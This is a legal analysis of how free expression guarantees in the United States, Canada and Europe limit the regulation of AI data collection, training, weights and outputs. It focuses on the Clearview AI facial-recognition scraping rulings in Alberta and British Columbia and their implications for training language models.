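# Free expression limits on regulating AI: data collection, training and model outputs in Canada, the United States and Europe

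## How free expression law tests a regulation

Freedom of expression is the right to hold opinions and to give and receive information without interference from the state. The First Amendment guarantees it in the United States, and section 2(b) of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees it in Canada. Most of Europe is covered by Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Union also has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights. Courts interpreted these texts in disputes over newspapers, protests and advertising. AI developers can now invoke them too, because they collect words and pictures in bulk, process them and offer products that generate more. When a government restricts any of these activities, a judge may require it to justify the restriction.

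Arguments about AI and free expression often confuse coverage with protection. Coverage is whether an activity counts as expression, so that the guarantee applies. Protection is whether the guarantee prevents the government from restricting covered expression, given its reasons for doing so. A free expression challenge to a safety rule for brake pads would fail at coverage, because the rule doesn't regulate expression. In Canada, the guarantee covers even hateful words, but a court may still uphold a ban on hate speech. Likewise, even if code is speech, that establishes only that it is covered, and a court could still uphold a restriction on it.

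### The four stages of a model

A government can regulate an AI model at four stages, and a lawyer can describe the activity at each stage as speech or as conduct.

Developers begin by scraping, or copying data from websites automatically and in bulk. People must gather facts before they can report them, and a journalist who downloads court records with a script is doing much the same thing as a scraper. But copying a billion pages does not yet communicate anything to anyone.

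The next stage is training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts its data well. Further training then shapes how it answers. Developers choose the data and which answers to reward, and these choices look a little like an editor's. But training also looks like an industrial process, because it uses electricity and data to produce a file and has no audience.

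Some developers release their models' weights. This resembles publishing a scientific result, since researchers study and modify each other's weights, but also handing over a machine, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without examining them.

Finally, outputs are the text, images or actions that a model produces in response to an input. A paragraph about tax law reads like speech whether a person or a model wrote it, but a model that deletes a database or makes a payment has done something other than speak, even though it acted by generating text.

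### Whose expression is at stake

Someone has to bring a free expression claim, and Coleman (2026), in *AI & the First Amendment*, a set of slides for Kentucky legislators, lists the candidates as developers, deployers (the hospitals, shops and banks that use a model in their work), users, and the people who read or share the results. Users have the easiest case, because someone who drafts a pamphlet with a model and hands it out is plainly speaking. The advocacy group FIRE compares AI to the printing press and the camera, as a tool people use to communicate.

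Developers have more difficulty claiming free expression protection. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that a generative model's text output is not protected speech because nobody communicates when the model produces it. *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) describes the question as unsettled in US law, and litigation over chatbots has only begun to test it. The constitutional scholar Alexander Tsesis argues in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* that AI systems themselves should not hold First Amendment rights, because rights presuppose consciousness and moral agency.

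A challenger usually does not need to show that an AI model has rights. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, leaves open whether AI as such has rights, but points out that restrictions on it can still raise serious constitutional problems if they affect human speakers, readers or listeners. A reader's interest in a text does not depend on whether a mind produced it. This argument is strongest for outputs. It is weaker for data collection and training, which have no audience, so the developer has to show that its own activity is expressive or that expression depends on it.

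### The United States: how does the law single out speech?

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", but the courts have extended it to every level of government. It does not bind private companies, so a website that blocks scrapers cannot violate it, nor can an AI company that makes its chatbot refuse a topic. A lawsuit between private parties can still raise the First Amendment, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power.

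Once speech is at stake, a great deal depends on how the law picks out what it restricts. A content-based law applies because of what is said: think of a statute forbidding chatbots to discuss elections. If it forbade them only to criticise the governor, it would also be viewpoint-based, because it favours one opinion over another. A noise limit for data centres is neither. Courts then choose a level of scrutiny, which is how hard they test the law:

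- Strict scrutiny is the usual test for content-based laws. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and it rarely succeeds.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to many content-neutral laws that burden speech, and to most restrictions on advertising. The government needs a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the rule.
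- Lenient review, which US lawyers call rational-basis review, applies to ordinary economic regulation. A law passes if it has a rational link to a legitimate aim, and most do.

The U.S. Supreme Court recently restated these rules forcefully in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counsellor who used only talk therapy, challenged a state ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, meaning attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts classed her sessions as professional conduct and applied rational-basis review. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. It found that the law, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint because it let counsellors support a client's identity exploration or gender transition but forbade them to help a client who wanted to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court sent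 the case back for more demanding scrutiny.

The U.S. Supreme Court's distinction between speech and conduct is useful for analysing AI regulation. Judges look at what the law restricts in the case before them, so it did not help Colorado that it called therapy a "treatment" or that its ban mostly reached physical practices. For the same reason, a statute would not change the analysis by declaring chatbot answers to be "conduct". A government can avoid strict scrutiny by showing that it restricts speech only because the speech is closely tied to unlawful conduct, such as offering contraband for sale. It can also do so by showing that it restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message. The Court's example was a ban on outdoor fires, which a city may enforce even against a protester burning a flag. By the same logic, a cap on a data centre's electricity use should avoid strict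 scrutiny, regardless of what the models trained there produce.

*Chiles* does not settle whether chatbot answers are speech that the First Amendment covers, because it involved a person talking to other people, which is about as clear a case of covered speech as exists. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, concludes that most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, are content-based and fail strict scrutiny. That conclusion depends on the First Amendment covering AI outputs, which Salib denies it does.

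Some speech gets less protection. Content-based laws do not automatically trigger strict scrutiny when they regulate a few historical categories of speech, including fraud, defamation and "fighting words", and the US Supreme Court has been reluctant to add to these categories. Commercial speech, meaning speech tied to selling a product or service, also gets less protection, although judges disagree about how far the category extends beyond advertisements.

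That disagreement matters a good deal for compelled speech, which is speech that the government requires, such as a mandatory disclosure. A law that dictates what a company must publish dictates content, so strict scrutiny is the default. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that disclosures which count as commercial speech can be judged under one of two easier tests, Central Hudson and Zauderer, named after earlier cases. The dispute over California's training-data law is largely about which of them applies.

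The most suspect restriction is a prior restraint, a government order or licence requirement that stops expression before it is published. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so a rule that punishes harmful publication afterwards is more likely to survive a court challenge than one that requires permission first. This distinction is directly relevant to proposals to require approval of AI models before release.

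### Canada: cover almost everything, then justify

Like the First Amendment, the Canadian Charter binds government and not private companies. Canadian judges, however, spend much less effort on classification. Section 2(b) protects "freedom of thought, belief, opinion and expression", and since *Irwin Toy*, a 1989 Supreme Court of Canada case about advertising to children, an activity has expressive content if it conveys or attempts to convey meaning. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 2(b)*, the government's guide to the clause, courts put three questions:

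1. Does the activity have expressive content?
2. Does its method or location take it outside the guarantee? Violence and threats of violence fall outside, and so do some places.
3. Does the government's action restrict the expression, in purpose or in effect?

The first test, whether an activity counts as expression, is easy to pass. Canadian courts have included hate speech, pornography, falsehoods, advertising and the noise from a nightclub's loudspeaker, but have excluded the sale of cigarettes and the yellow colouring of margarine. Expression can also include every phase of a communication, from creation through distribution to receipt, and the Department of Justice Canada adds that nobody need understand the message. A developer who publishes model weights could rely on this broad definition. A government lawyer would answer that the weights are a product, like cigarettes, and that selling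 a product conveys nothing.

At the third question, a law whose purpose is to restrict content automatically infringes section 2(b). If a law restricts expression only in its effect, the claimant must show that the expression serves truth-seeking, democratic participation or self-fulfilment. The Centre for Free Expression (2022), a research and advocacy centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, objects that this burden creates a hierarchy among speakers, and that *Irwin Toy* moved the real argument from section 2(b) to the question of justification. The Department of Justice Canada observes that judges now apply the burden loosely and readily find a restriction. If so, the hierarchy is weaker, but the objection that the real argument has moved to justification still applies.

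That place is section 1 of the Charter, which allows limits that the government can justify in a free and democratic society. The limit must have a legal basis. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986) the Supreme Court of Canada then set out what the government has to prove:

1. The objective is pressing and substantial.
2. The measure has a rational connection to that objective.
3. The measure impairs the right as little as reasonably possible.
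4. The benefits of the measure outweigh the harm it does to the right.

The last three steps make up the proportionality test, and many laws fail the third step, minimal impairment. Judges do not weigh all expression equally when they apply this test. Sethi (2012), in *Beyond Irwin Toy*, describes the resulting tension, since the Charter covers all expression at first sight but not all of it is equally worthy of protection. Political argument is near the core of the right, so a government needs a stronger case to restrict it than to restrict advertising.

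The same test applies to compelled speech. Section 2(b) includes a right to say nothing, and a duty to file reports may restrict expression if it is backed by fines or imprisonment. An AI company ordered to publish safety reports in Canada could probably show that the order restricts its expression. The government would then have to justify the order under *Oakes*, which is fairly easy if the required report is modest and factual.

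### Europe: expression against other rights

The first paragraph of Article 10 of the European Convention guarantees freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information, and companies can rely on it. Doughty Street Chambers' *Russia's measures to restrict access to social media platforms violate Article 10* reports that Twitter and Meta brought two of the cases in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in January 2026. The second paragraph permits restrictions, which the Court tests in three steps. The restriction must have a basis in law clear enough for people to foresee its consequences. It must pursue one of the listed aims, such as public safety, the protection of health, or the rights of others. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate.

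National authorities get some room for judgement on that last step, called the margin of appreciation. *Freedom of Expression*, an overview of the Strasbourg case law, notes that this margin narrows for political speech, whereas it is wide for commercial speech. Article 10 does not forbid prior restraints outright, and it lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, but the Court examines prior restraints with particular care.

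European law differs most sharply from United States law on privacy. Article 8 of the Convention guarantees respect for private and family life. Like Article 10, it states the right and then the permitted limits, according to LexisNexis's guidance for lawyers. The Strasbourg Court held in *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012) that the two rights deserve equal respect, and that the result should not depend on whether the publisher complains under Article 10 or the person in the photograph under Article 8. Judges balance the rights by considering factors such as the publication's contribution to public debate, how well known the person is, and how the publisher got the material.

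Article 8 can also require a state to protect people from private companies, so a European government may breach the Convention by doing too little about a firm that misuses people's photographs. In American courts, privacy is usually the government's justification for a law, and that justification must satisfy the level of scrutiny that applies to the speech.

EU law adds its own protections through the EU Charter, which binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they carry out EU law. Article 7 protects private life, and Article 11 protects expression and information. Article 8 separately protects personal data and requires anyone processing it to do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legal basis. Under Article 52, a limit on any of these rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be proportionate, and be necessary to serve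 a public interest or protect other people's rights. Article 52 also gives Charter rights that appear in the Convention the same meaning as they have there.

A law with legitimate aims can still fail this test. The Institute of European Media Law's *Annual ERA/EMR Conference on European Media Law 2026* (2026) summarises an EU Court of Justice ruling on a national media law that barred broadcasters with repeated infringements from applying for temporary frequencies. The law's aims, which included protecting cultural identity and media competition, were legitimate, but it failed under Article 11 because it went further than those aims required.

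### A city bans commercial leaflets

Suppose a city, tired of litter, forbids the distribution of commercial leaflets and leaves newspapers and political flyers alone.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld such a ban in New York in *Valentine v. Chrestensen* (1942), treating purely commercial advertising as outside the First Amendment. It abandoned that view in the 1970s, so the First Amendment now covers the leaflets. The ban is content-based, since an inspector has to read a leaflet to know whether it is commercial, but a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny because the ban restricts commercial speech. The ban would still be vulnerable. In *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network, Inc.* (1993), Cincinnati had ordered the removal of 62 newsracks holding free advertising magazines, out of 1,500 to 2,000 racks on its streets, to improve safety and appearance. The Supreme Court found no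 "reasonable fit" between the order and those goals, because newspaper racks cluttered the pavement just as much and the city had not tried limiting the size or number of racks. The imaginary city's ban has the same weakness, because discarded newspapers are also litter.

A Canadian court would find that the leaflets convey meaning and that the ban restricts them, and would move quickly to section 1. Reducing litter is a respectable objective, and a ban is rationally connected to it, but the ban would have trouble with minimal impairment. In *Ramsden v. Peterborough* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a city's total ban on posters on public property because lesser measures were available. A milder rule survived a challenge in Quebec. According to the Supreme Court's file in *Médias Transcontinental S.E.N.C. v. Ville de Mirabel*, Mirabel in 2019 allowed printed advertising to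 be delivered only to homes displaying a sign that asked for it. The distributor of the Publisac, a bag of flyers and local newspapers, argued that the by-law violated its freedom of expression. The distributor lost at trial in 2022 and on appeal in 2023, then dropped its application to the Supreme Court in April 2024.

In Europe, whether free expression law covers advertising can depend on which text the distributor invokes. According to an explanatory note in the Dutch municipal gazette, the Gemeenteblad (2021), the free expression clause of the Dutch Constitution does not apply to commercial advertising. Article 10 of the Convention does apply, so a city defending a ban under it would have to show that preventing litter serves one of the listed aims, perhaps health or the rights of others, and that a full ban is proportionate. The wide margin allowed for regulating commercial speech would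 help the city's case, but the existence of less restrictive rules would count against it.

Dutch cities chose a gentler rule, under which residents opt in to advertising with a sticker. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld Amsterdam's version in September 2021, although the trade associations had argued mainly from property rights. Utrecht also required the sticker for free local newspapers. The trade outlet INCT reported that an appeal court suspended that requirement as apparently contrary to press freedom, and the Supreme Court held it unlawful on the same day as the Amsterdam ruling. Including newspapers would have made Cincinnati's ban more even-handed, but it made Utrecht's rule unlawful because the city was then restricting the press.

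## Clearview AI and the Canadian Charter

Scraping is the first stage at which a government can regulate a model. The main Canadian ruling on whether free expression law protects scraping came from a dispute over facial recognition. In May 2025 an Alberta judge held that section 2(b) of the Charter can protect the use of a bot, or automated program, to copy photographs from the web. He also struck words out of a privacy regulation because they restricted too much expression. Clearview AI, the company that brought the case, still lost because a separate part of the same privacy law forbids using personal information for unreasonable purposes.

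### How the company works and why regulators objected

Clearview AI is a private US company that sells facial recognition searches, mostly to police forces and other government agencies. According to *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), a decision of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, the company's software crawls public websites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube and copies the faces it detects, along with each page's title, link and description. It measures each face and turns the measurements into a faceprint, a numerical description that can identify the person. When an officer uploads a photograph of an unknown suspect, the software returns the pictures with matching faceprints and links to the pages they came from. The database held about three billion images in 2017 and 30 billion by 2023.

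Clearview does not ask the people in the pictures for permission. In *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, a commentary on the Alberta case, law professor Teresa Scassa points out that the faceprints stay in the database even if someone takes the original photograph off the internet.

A New York Times article brought Clearview AI to public attention in 2020. The company had already given trial accounts to Canadian police, including the Calgary and Edmonton forces and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to Canadian Lawyer's case summary, *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. In February 2020, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened a joint investigation. Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada that July, during the investigation.

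The commissioners reported in February 2021 that Clearview had broken the law in all four jurisdictions. It had collected personal information without consent, and for a purpose that a reasonable person would not consider appropriate. They said that a false match could damage someone's reputation, and that everyone else in the database was under continual mass surveillance. They recommended that the company stay out of the Canadian market, stop collecting images of Canadians' faces and delete those it had. Clearview confirmed that it had left the market, but rejected the other recommendations as unjustified and said it could not carry them out.

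The federal commissioner cannot issue orders, but the three provincial commissioners can, and each turned the recommendations into an order. Clearview challenged all three orders in court.

### Why Alberta's law applied

Justice Colin Feasby of the Court of King's Bench, Alberta's superior trial court, decided the Alberta case on 8 May 2025. Clearview argued first that Alberta could not regulate it at all, because it was an American company that took most of its pictures from websites hosted outside Canada.

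A Canadian province can regulate an outside company that has a "real and substantial connection" to the province. Justice Feasby found that Clearview had this connection to Alberta because it had marketed its service to police there and the information belonged to Albertans. He also inferred that some of the pictures came from servers in the province, although nobody had proved where the social media platforms kept their servers. Clearview had since left the province, but he said the rule of law "would not mean much" if a company could escape an investigation by leaving (quoted in the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King’s Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality*, 2025).

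The statute at issue was Alberta's Personal Information Protection Act, known as PIPA. It limits companies in two separate ways, which the judge compared to a belt and suspenders:

- **Consent (the belt).** A company needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose their personal information, unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that is "publicly available".
- **Reasonable purpose (the suspenders).** Even with consent or an exception, a company may handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

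Clearview had to get past both.

### A narrow reading of "publicly available"

The Alberta government defined "publicly available" information in a regulation in 2003, before the large social media platforms existed. Section 7(e) covers information in a publication, "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper", in print or electronic form, if the public has access to the publication and it is reasonable to assume that the person it is about provided the information. In ordinary usage, most people would also call a public Instagram photograph publicly available.

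Alberta's commissioner read this definition as excluding social media. Clearview replied that the words "not limited to" left the list of examples open. Canadian courts usually ask only whether an official's interpretation of a statute is reasonable, so the judge did not have to choose the best reading. He accepted the commissioner's for two reasons. Courts treat privacy as a quasi-constitutional right, so they interpret exceptions to it narrowly. They also read a general word in light of the examples that follow it, and the examples here were magazines, books and newspapers, which have editors and are sold to the public, unlike a person's holiday photographs on Facebook.

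Clearview's constitutional argument arose from this defeat. Under the commissioner's narrow reading, the exception covered almost nothing on the open internet, so a company that wanted to collect pictures there needed the consent of everyone in them. If the commissioner had read the exception to include social media, Clearview would not have needed consent, and the consent rule would not have restricted its expression.

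### When a bot's copying counts as expression

The judge then considered the three questions that decide whether section 2(b) applies, starting with whether the activity has expressive content. Technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) published long extracts from this part of the judgment.

Clearview argued that it used its pictures to provide a service that gives customers information, and that providing this service was expressive. The judge thought that scraping alone expresses nothing, but he relied on *R. v. Sharpe*, a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that section 2(b) protects possessing expressive material because possession is closely connected to developing thoughts and opinions. He reasoned that if the Charter protects having the material, it may also protect gathering it. On this reasoning, the Charter can protect a scraper that copies material as a step towards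 communicating something.

Whether a company can claim Charter protection for scraping depends on what it does with the data afterwards. A firm can claim protection if it scrapes pictures in order to show them to customers, but probably not if it stores them with no plan to communicate anything. This fits Canada's broad approach to what freedom of expression covers.

The reasoning in *Sharpe* still does not easily extend to Clearview, because it concerned a person whose possession of a text feeds their own thinking, and a bot has no thoughts to develop. The judge seems to answer this with his view of free expression as a social right, which he took from the legal scholar Richard Moon. On that view, expression matters because people create meaning together, so the relevant people are those who eventually use the information.

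Clearview no longer served customers in Canada, so any expression now took place abroad, where the Charter arguably did not protect it. Scassa explains that the judge nevertheless held that Alberta's law still restricted the company's expression, because Clearview had once offered the service there and could do so again.

### Justifying the restriction

Alberta then had to justify the restriction under section 1. The judge found the rule clear enough because a company like Clearview and its lawyers could work out from the Act and regulation that the exception did not cover social media.

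The commissioner argued that Clearview's expression deserved little weight because it was commercial. The judge declined to rank it as low-value from the outset. He said instead that proportionate regulation is often consistent with the character of commercial expression, so the government must still show that its rule is proportionate.

Clearview conceded the first two steps of the *Oakes* test. It accepted that giving people some control over their personal information is a pressing and substantial objective, and that requiring consent is rationally connected to it. It had little choice, because the Supreme Court of Canada had already reached both conclusions about the same Act in *Alberta v. UFCW Local 401* (2013). In that case a union had filmed people crossing its picket line, and the Court held that Alberta's privacy law restricted the union's expression too severely.

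The argument was therefore about minimal impairment, and the judge decided it by comparing Clearview with Google. He found as a fact that ordinary search engines also collect, use and disclose personal information from the open web. He shared the commissioner's reading of the law, under which Google could not index pictures of people in Alberta without each person's consent. The commissioner pointed out that website operators can opt out of Google's index, whereas Clearview offers no such choice. The judge agreed that this was a real difference, but the regulation did not take it into account. Its exception to the consent requirement depended on the source of the information, not the purpose for which it was used, so the requirement applied to both companies.

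He found the regulation overbroad because he saw no good reason to apply the requirement to search engines. Someone who posts a picture without using privacy settings expects search engines to find it, and sometimes posts it for that reason.

The consent requirement also failed the last step, which weighs benefits against harms. Consent gives people control over information about themselves, which supports their autonomy and dignity. The judge weighed this against the damage to search engines, which he called perhaps the most important way people find information online. He took judicial notice of their importance, meaning he accepted it as common knowledge without requiring evidence. He also weighed the consent requirement separately from the rest of the Act, which made it harder to defend because the reasonable-purpose rule would still protect people without it.

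Clearview thus won the constitutional argument largely because Alberta's rule also limited Google's expression, although Google was not a party. Google's expression mattered because the court had to decide whether Alberta could justify the rule as written. Alberta probably has a good reason to require consent for a database of faceprints, and the judge acknowledged its interest in protecting people who post pictures on terms that limit their use, but the rule covered far more than that. A province that wanted to restrict facial recognition could avoid this problem by writing a rule that applied only to that technology.

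### The words the judge struck out

Commentators describe the result differently. Sookman writes that the court found sections 12, 17 and 20 of the Act unconstitutional, which are the sections Clearview had asked the court to declare invalid. The law firm WeirFoulds reports that provisions of both the Act and the regulation are unconstitutional.

The order was narrower than either description suggests. The judge found that the Act and the regulation together limited expression without justification, and he named section 14(e) of the Act, the exception for collecting publicly available information, and section 7(e) of the regulation. But he removed only the phrase "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper" from section 7(e). The wording of the Act and the general requirement of consent are unchanged.

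Without those examples, "publication" takes its ordinary meaning, which the judge defined as "something that has been intentionally made public". Pictures and personal information that someone posts without privacy settings now count as publications, and a company does not need consent to use them. He thought this remedy interfered least with the legislature's intent, and added that the government could easily amend the regulation if it disliked the result.

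The judge's remedy is broader than his reasoning. He objected to requiring consent from search engines, but he removed the requirement for everyone who collects unprotected posts, including companies that build faceprints. He could hardly have written an exception for search engines himself, since that is the legislature's job. Until the legislature writes one, Alberta law distinguishes search engines from surveillance companies only through the reasonable-purpose rule.

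Scassa raises a different objection, which is that the rest of section 7(e) is still in force, so it must still be reasonable to assume that the person provided the information. Much of the information about people online came from somebody else, including photographs from parties and family events, gossip, accusations, and intimate images shared without the person's consent. A scraper that copies everything cannot easily separate this material from pictures that people chose to publish of themselves. The condition could therefore exclude much of what a scraper collects, and a company that relied on the ruling without sorting its data would be taking a risk.

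### Why Clearview still lost

After the judge removed the phrase, Clearview no longer needed consent for unprotected posts, but it still had to show that its purpose was reasonable. Clearview described the purpose as providing a service to law enforcement agencies, under terms of use that allowed only legitimate investigations. The commissioner described the purpose as identifying and watching people for a private company's profit. The judge accepted the commissioner's description and upheld the finding that the purpose was unreasonable.

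According to McCarthy Tétrault, the judge reasoned that Clearview had indiscriminately scraped images of millions of people, including children, and used them for something unrelated to the social or professional reasons people had for posting them. It had also created a risk of serious harm through mistaken identification and data breaches. Selling the service did not by itself make the purpose unreasonable, although the judge thought it could matter when a company makes money from pictures that people had meant to share with family and friends.

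He stressed that this test is specific to each organisation. A finding against Clearview therefore has no automatic effect on search engines, and he said it "does not threaten the operations of the internet". Unlike the consent rule, which had failed because it ignored purpose, the reasonable-purpose rule takes purpose into account.

The flexibility of the reasonable purpose requirement burdens free expression, because a company may not know whether its purpose is reasonable until a commissioner has ruled on it. Clearview's Charter challenge and the *Oakes* analysis both concerned the consent requirement. A future challenger could argue that letting officials decide which uses of public information are appropriate also limits section 2(b). The government would have a stronger defence than it had in Clearview's case, since the reasonable purpose requirement lets officials treat Google and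 Clearview differently.

Finally, Clearview argued that it could not obey the order because its software cannot identify which faces belong to Albertans. The judge replied that a company cannot use the way it has chosen to run its business as an excuse. He gave Clearview 50 days to report on its progress, including on steps like those it had agreed to in an Illinois settlement.

### British Columbia never reached the Charter question

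The Supreme Court of British Columbia, a trial court, had upheld that province's order five months earlier, in December 2024. The law firm BLG's *Alberta judgment opens the door to the legitimization of data scraping* notes that the judge refused to let Clearview raise arguments about Charter values that it had not made earlier in the case.

On 18 February 2026 the Court of Appeal for British Columbia unanimously dismissed Clearview's appeal. Clearview raised the Charter only as an aid to interpretation, complaining that the commissioner had ignored its Charter argument when deciding what "publicly available" meant. Justice Iyer, who wrote the judgment, said that the Charter can help to interpret a provision only if the provision is ambiguous, and that the commissioner had reasonably treated this one as clear. She did not decide whether the provision, as the commissioner read it, violates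 section 2(b).

She interpreted the list of magazines, books and newspapers much as Justice Feasby had, and cited his judgment on the point. She added that authors create most of what a magazine contains, whereas users create most of what is on social media. At Clearview's request, the Alberta court had also considered whether the rule is constitutional when read this way.

Scassa attributes the split between the provinces to a slight difference in the wording of their regulations. British Columbia's regulation uses "including" without "but not limited to", and does not require that the person provided the information. Either difference seems unlikely to make the regulation constitutional, because search engines index pictures of people in British Columbia too, and the province's exception also depends on the source of the information. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq argues that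 the British Columbia and federal statutes are likely to have the same constitutional defect as Alberta's. That seems right if Justice Feasby's reasoning is sound, but a trial ruling from Alberta does not bind courts elsewhere.

The two courts also weigh the interests differently. Following a 2024 Federal Court of Appeal decision about Facebook, the British Columbia appeal judges said that the province's Act balances a company's need for information against an individual's right to privacy. On that view, the company has no competing right. BLG observe that Justice Feasby treated the two interests as almost equal, which is in tension with the Facebook decision. But that decision was about how to interpret a privacy statute. A company that brings a Charter challenge does have a right to rely on, and a legislature can't remove that right by leaving it out of a purpose clause.

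The British Columbia court went further than the Alberta court on jurisdiction, and this part of its judgment may matter more to AI developers. It held that the province could regulate Clearview's activities after July 2020, when the company had no customers there and was only collecting pictures. Clearview warned that a single photograph of one person in British Columbia would then bring any company in the world under the Act. Justice Iyer answered that Clearview had systematically collected billions of images and claimed it could not exclude the province. She thought the opposite conclusion would put any company that collects data worldwide beyond the reach of local privacy law. A developer that trains on a crawl of the whole web is in a similar position, even if it has no office or customers in the province.

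### The appeals

According to BLG, Clearview has appealed the Alberta judgment on whether Alberta's law applies to it and whether its purpose was unreasonable. Neither point concerns the Charter, so unless the commissioner or the province has challenged the Charter part of the ruling, the Alberta Court of Appeal could decide the case without saying whether scraping is expression. The commissioner's *Judicial Reviews* page listed the appeal for 9 October 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December.

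Clearview has also asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the British Columbia case. The Court chooses most of its cases, so a losing party must first apply for permission, called leave to appeal. Clearview applied on 20 April 2026 and filed its last reply on 1 June, according to the Court's public docket for file 42312, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). The docket showed no decision on 4 June, and there has been no sign of one since. Even if the Court takes the case, it may not reach the section 2(b) question, because Clearview did not challenge the British Columbia regulation under the Charter in the lower courts.

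The Quebec case is further behind. *Scraping The Surface* (Davidson and Ariganello, 2026) reports that in March 2025 the Court of Quebec partly granted Clearview's request to keep some material confidential, but that it had not ruled on the order itself by April 2026.

The claim that the Charter protects scraping still depends on one trial judge's decision. Other Canadian judges may find that decision persuasive, but they are free to disagree.

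### Does the ruling protect AI training?

Justice Feasby did not discuss language models, but several commentators have applied his reasoning to scraping public posts for training data. Sookman thinks the judgment strongly suggests that companies could lawfully collect such posts for training in Alberta, and arguably elsewhere in Canada, as long as people would view the purpose as reasonable. BLG thinks courts may treat training the same way as search, but warns businesses not to read the decision as permission to scrape whatever they like.

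A developer would first have to argue that scraping for training is part of a process that conveys meaning, because the finished model produces text for people to read. The connection is looser than in Clearview's case, because Clearview shows its customers the pictures it copied, with links to the originals, whereas a language model usually produces new text and any one post has a tiny effect on it. A court might find the connection too remote. But section 2(b) is easy to satisfy, and a judge who accepted a faceprint search as expression would probably accept a chatbot.

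In Alberta the developer would next rely on the wider meaning of "publication" to avoid needing consent. This works for posts that people made public themselves, but less well for everything other people posted about them.

In another province, or under the federal Act, the developer would have to bring its own Charter challenge and show that the consent rule is overbroad. It could use the search engine comparison, as Clearview did. A government defending the rule would reply that training is different from search, but this reply would not help much if the rule also covers search engines.

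The hardest stage is the reasonable-purpose test. According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, the commissioners considered how sensitive the information was, whether the company had a legitimate need for it, whether collecting it would meet that need, whether a less intrusive method would work as well at similar cost, and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefits.

Some of what counted against Clearview also counts against AI developers, who collect data indiscriminately, from children as well as adults, for purposes unrelated to why people posted it. Clearview took data from websites that had not agreed to it, and continued after Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn sent letters telling it to stop. Ignoring similar letters would count against a developer too.

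Training a language model differs from Clearview's use of faceprints mainly in sensitivity and harm. A faceprint is hard to change and exists to identify someone, often so that police can investigate them. A language model learns general patterns from its data, and its developer usually doesn't care who wrote any particular sentence. Training therefore looks much more reasonable than Clearview's business, though less so if the model repeats private details about named people or customers use it to identify someone.

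Scassa thinks Justice Feasby's reasons suggest that he might well accept training on both counts. She argues that people now use generative AI even more widely than search engines, and that requiring consent from everyone whose information appears online is impractical. However, his reasoning about search engines relied on what people expect when they post. People who leave a profile public expect Google to find it, but those who posted in 2010 could not have expected a company to train a language model on their posts, and it isn't obvious that most people expect this even now. A judge who gave weight to these expectations could allow indexing and still require consent for training.

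Scassa also worries about the ruling's effect on privacy. EU law can allow companies to process some data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, but it requires other safeguards, such as privacy risk assessments. Canadian law has fewer such safeguards, so widening the exception in Alberta removed a protection without replacing it. She would prefer a legitimate-interest rule with stronger duties attached. Legislators would have to write it, and the federal reform bill she hoped they would revive had stalled.

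### The ChatGPT investigation and the Google case

The same four commissioners' offices have been jointly investigating OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to BLG, one question is whether OpenAI obtained valid and meaningful consent to collect, use and disclose Canadians' personal information. The commissioners had published no findings when BLG and Scassa wrote in 2025. Scassa thought the findings were overdue and suspected that the commissioners were waiting for the Alberta judgment.

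The judgment made the commissioners' task harder. In 2021 they had agreed that the "publicly available" exceptions in their statutes did not cover social media. British Columbia's appeal court has since endorsed that reading for its own province, but the judgment removed the words that supported it in Alberta. If the commissioners find that OpenAI needed consent to use public posts, the company could answer that the Alberta regulation no longer requires it, and that the other statutes violate section 2(b) for the same reason. The commissioners could reply that training is not expression, or that Clearview's victory was really about search engines. They could also avoid most of the constitutional argument by asking whether OpenAI's purpose was reasonable.

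Michael Harvey, British Columbia's commissioner, was still unhappy about scraping eight months after his office won its appeal against Clearview. In his October *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, Harvey (2026) complained that companies scrape and make money from people's data, often without their consent or knowledge.

The federal commissioner has gone to court over the activity that Justice Feasby used as his example of valuable expression. Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case* (2026) reported in August that the commissioner had asked the Federal Court to order Google to de-list specific search results, after the company refused to follow his recommendations. De-listing removes a page from search results but leaves it online. CANTECH Law's *Alberta Court declares that requiring consent for collecting information*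 (2025), a notice from a technology lawyers' association, had noted that the Alberta ruling has implications for this "right to be forgotten".

The ruling helps Google at the first stage of its argument, because the court treated indexing as valuable expressive activity and recognised that people in Alberta depend on search engines for their own expression. An order to hide particular results also restricts particular content, so a court should readily find that such an order limits section 2(b).

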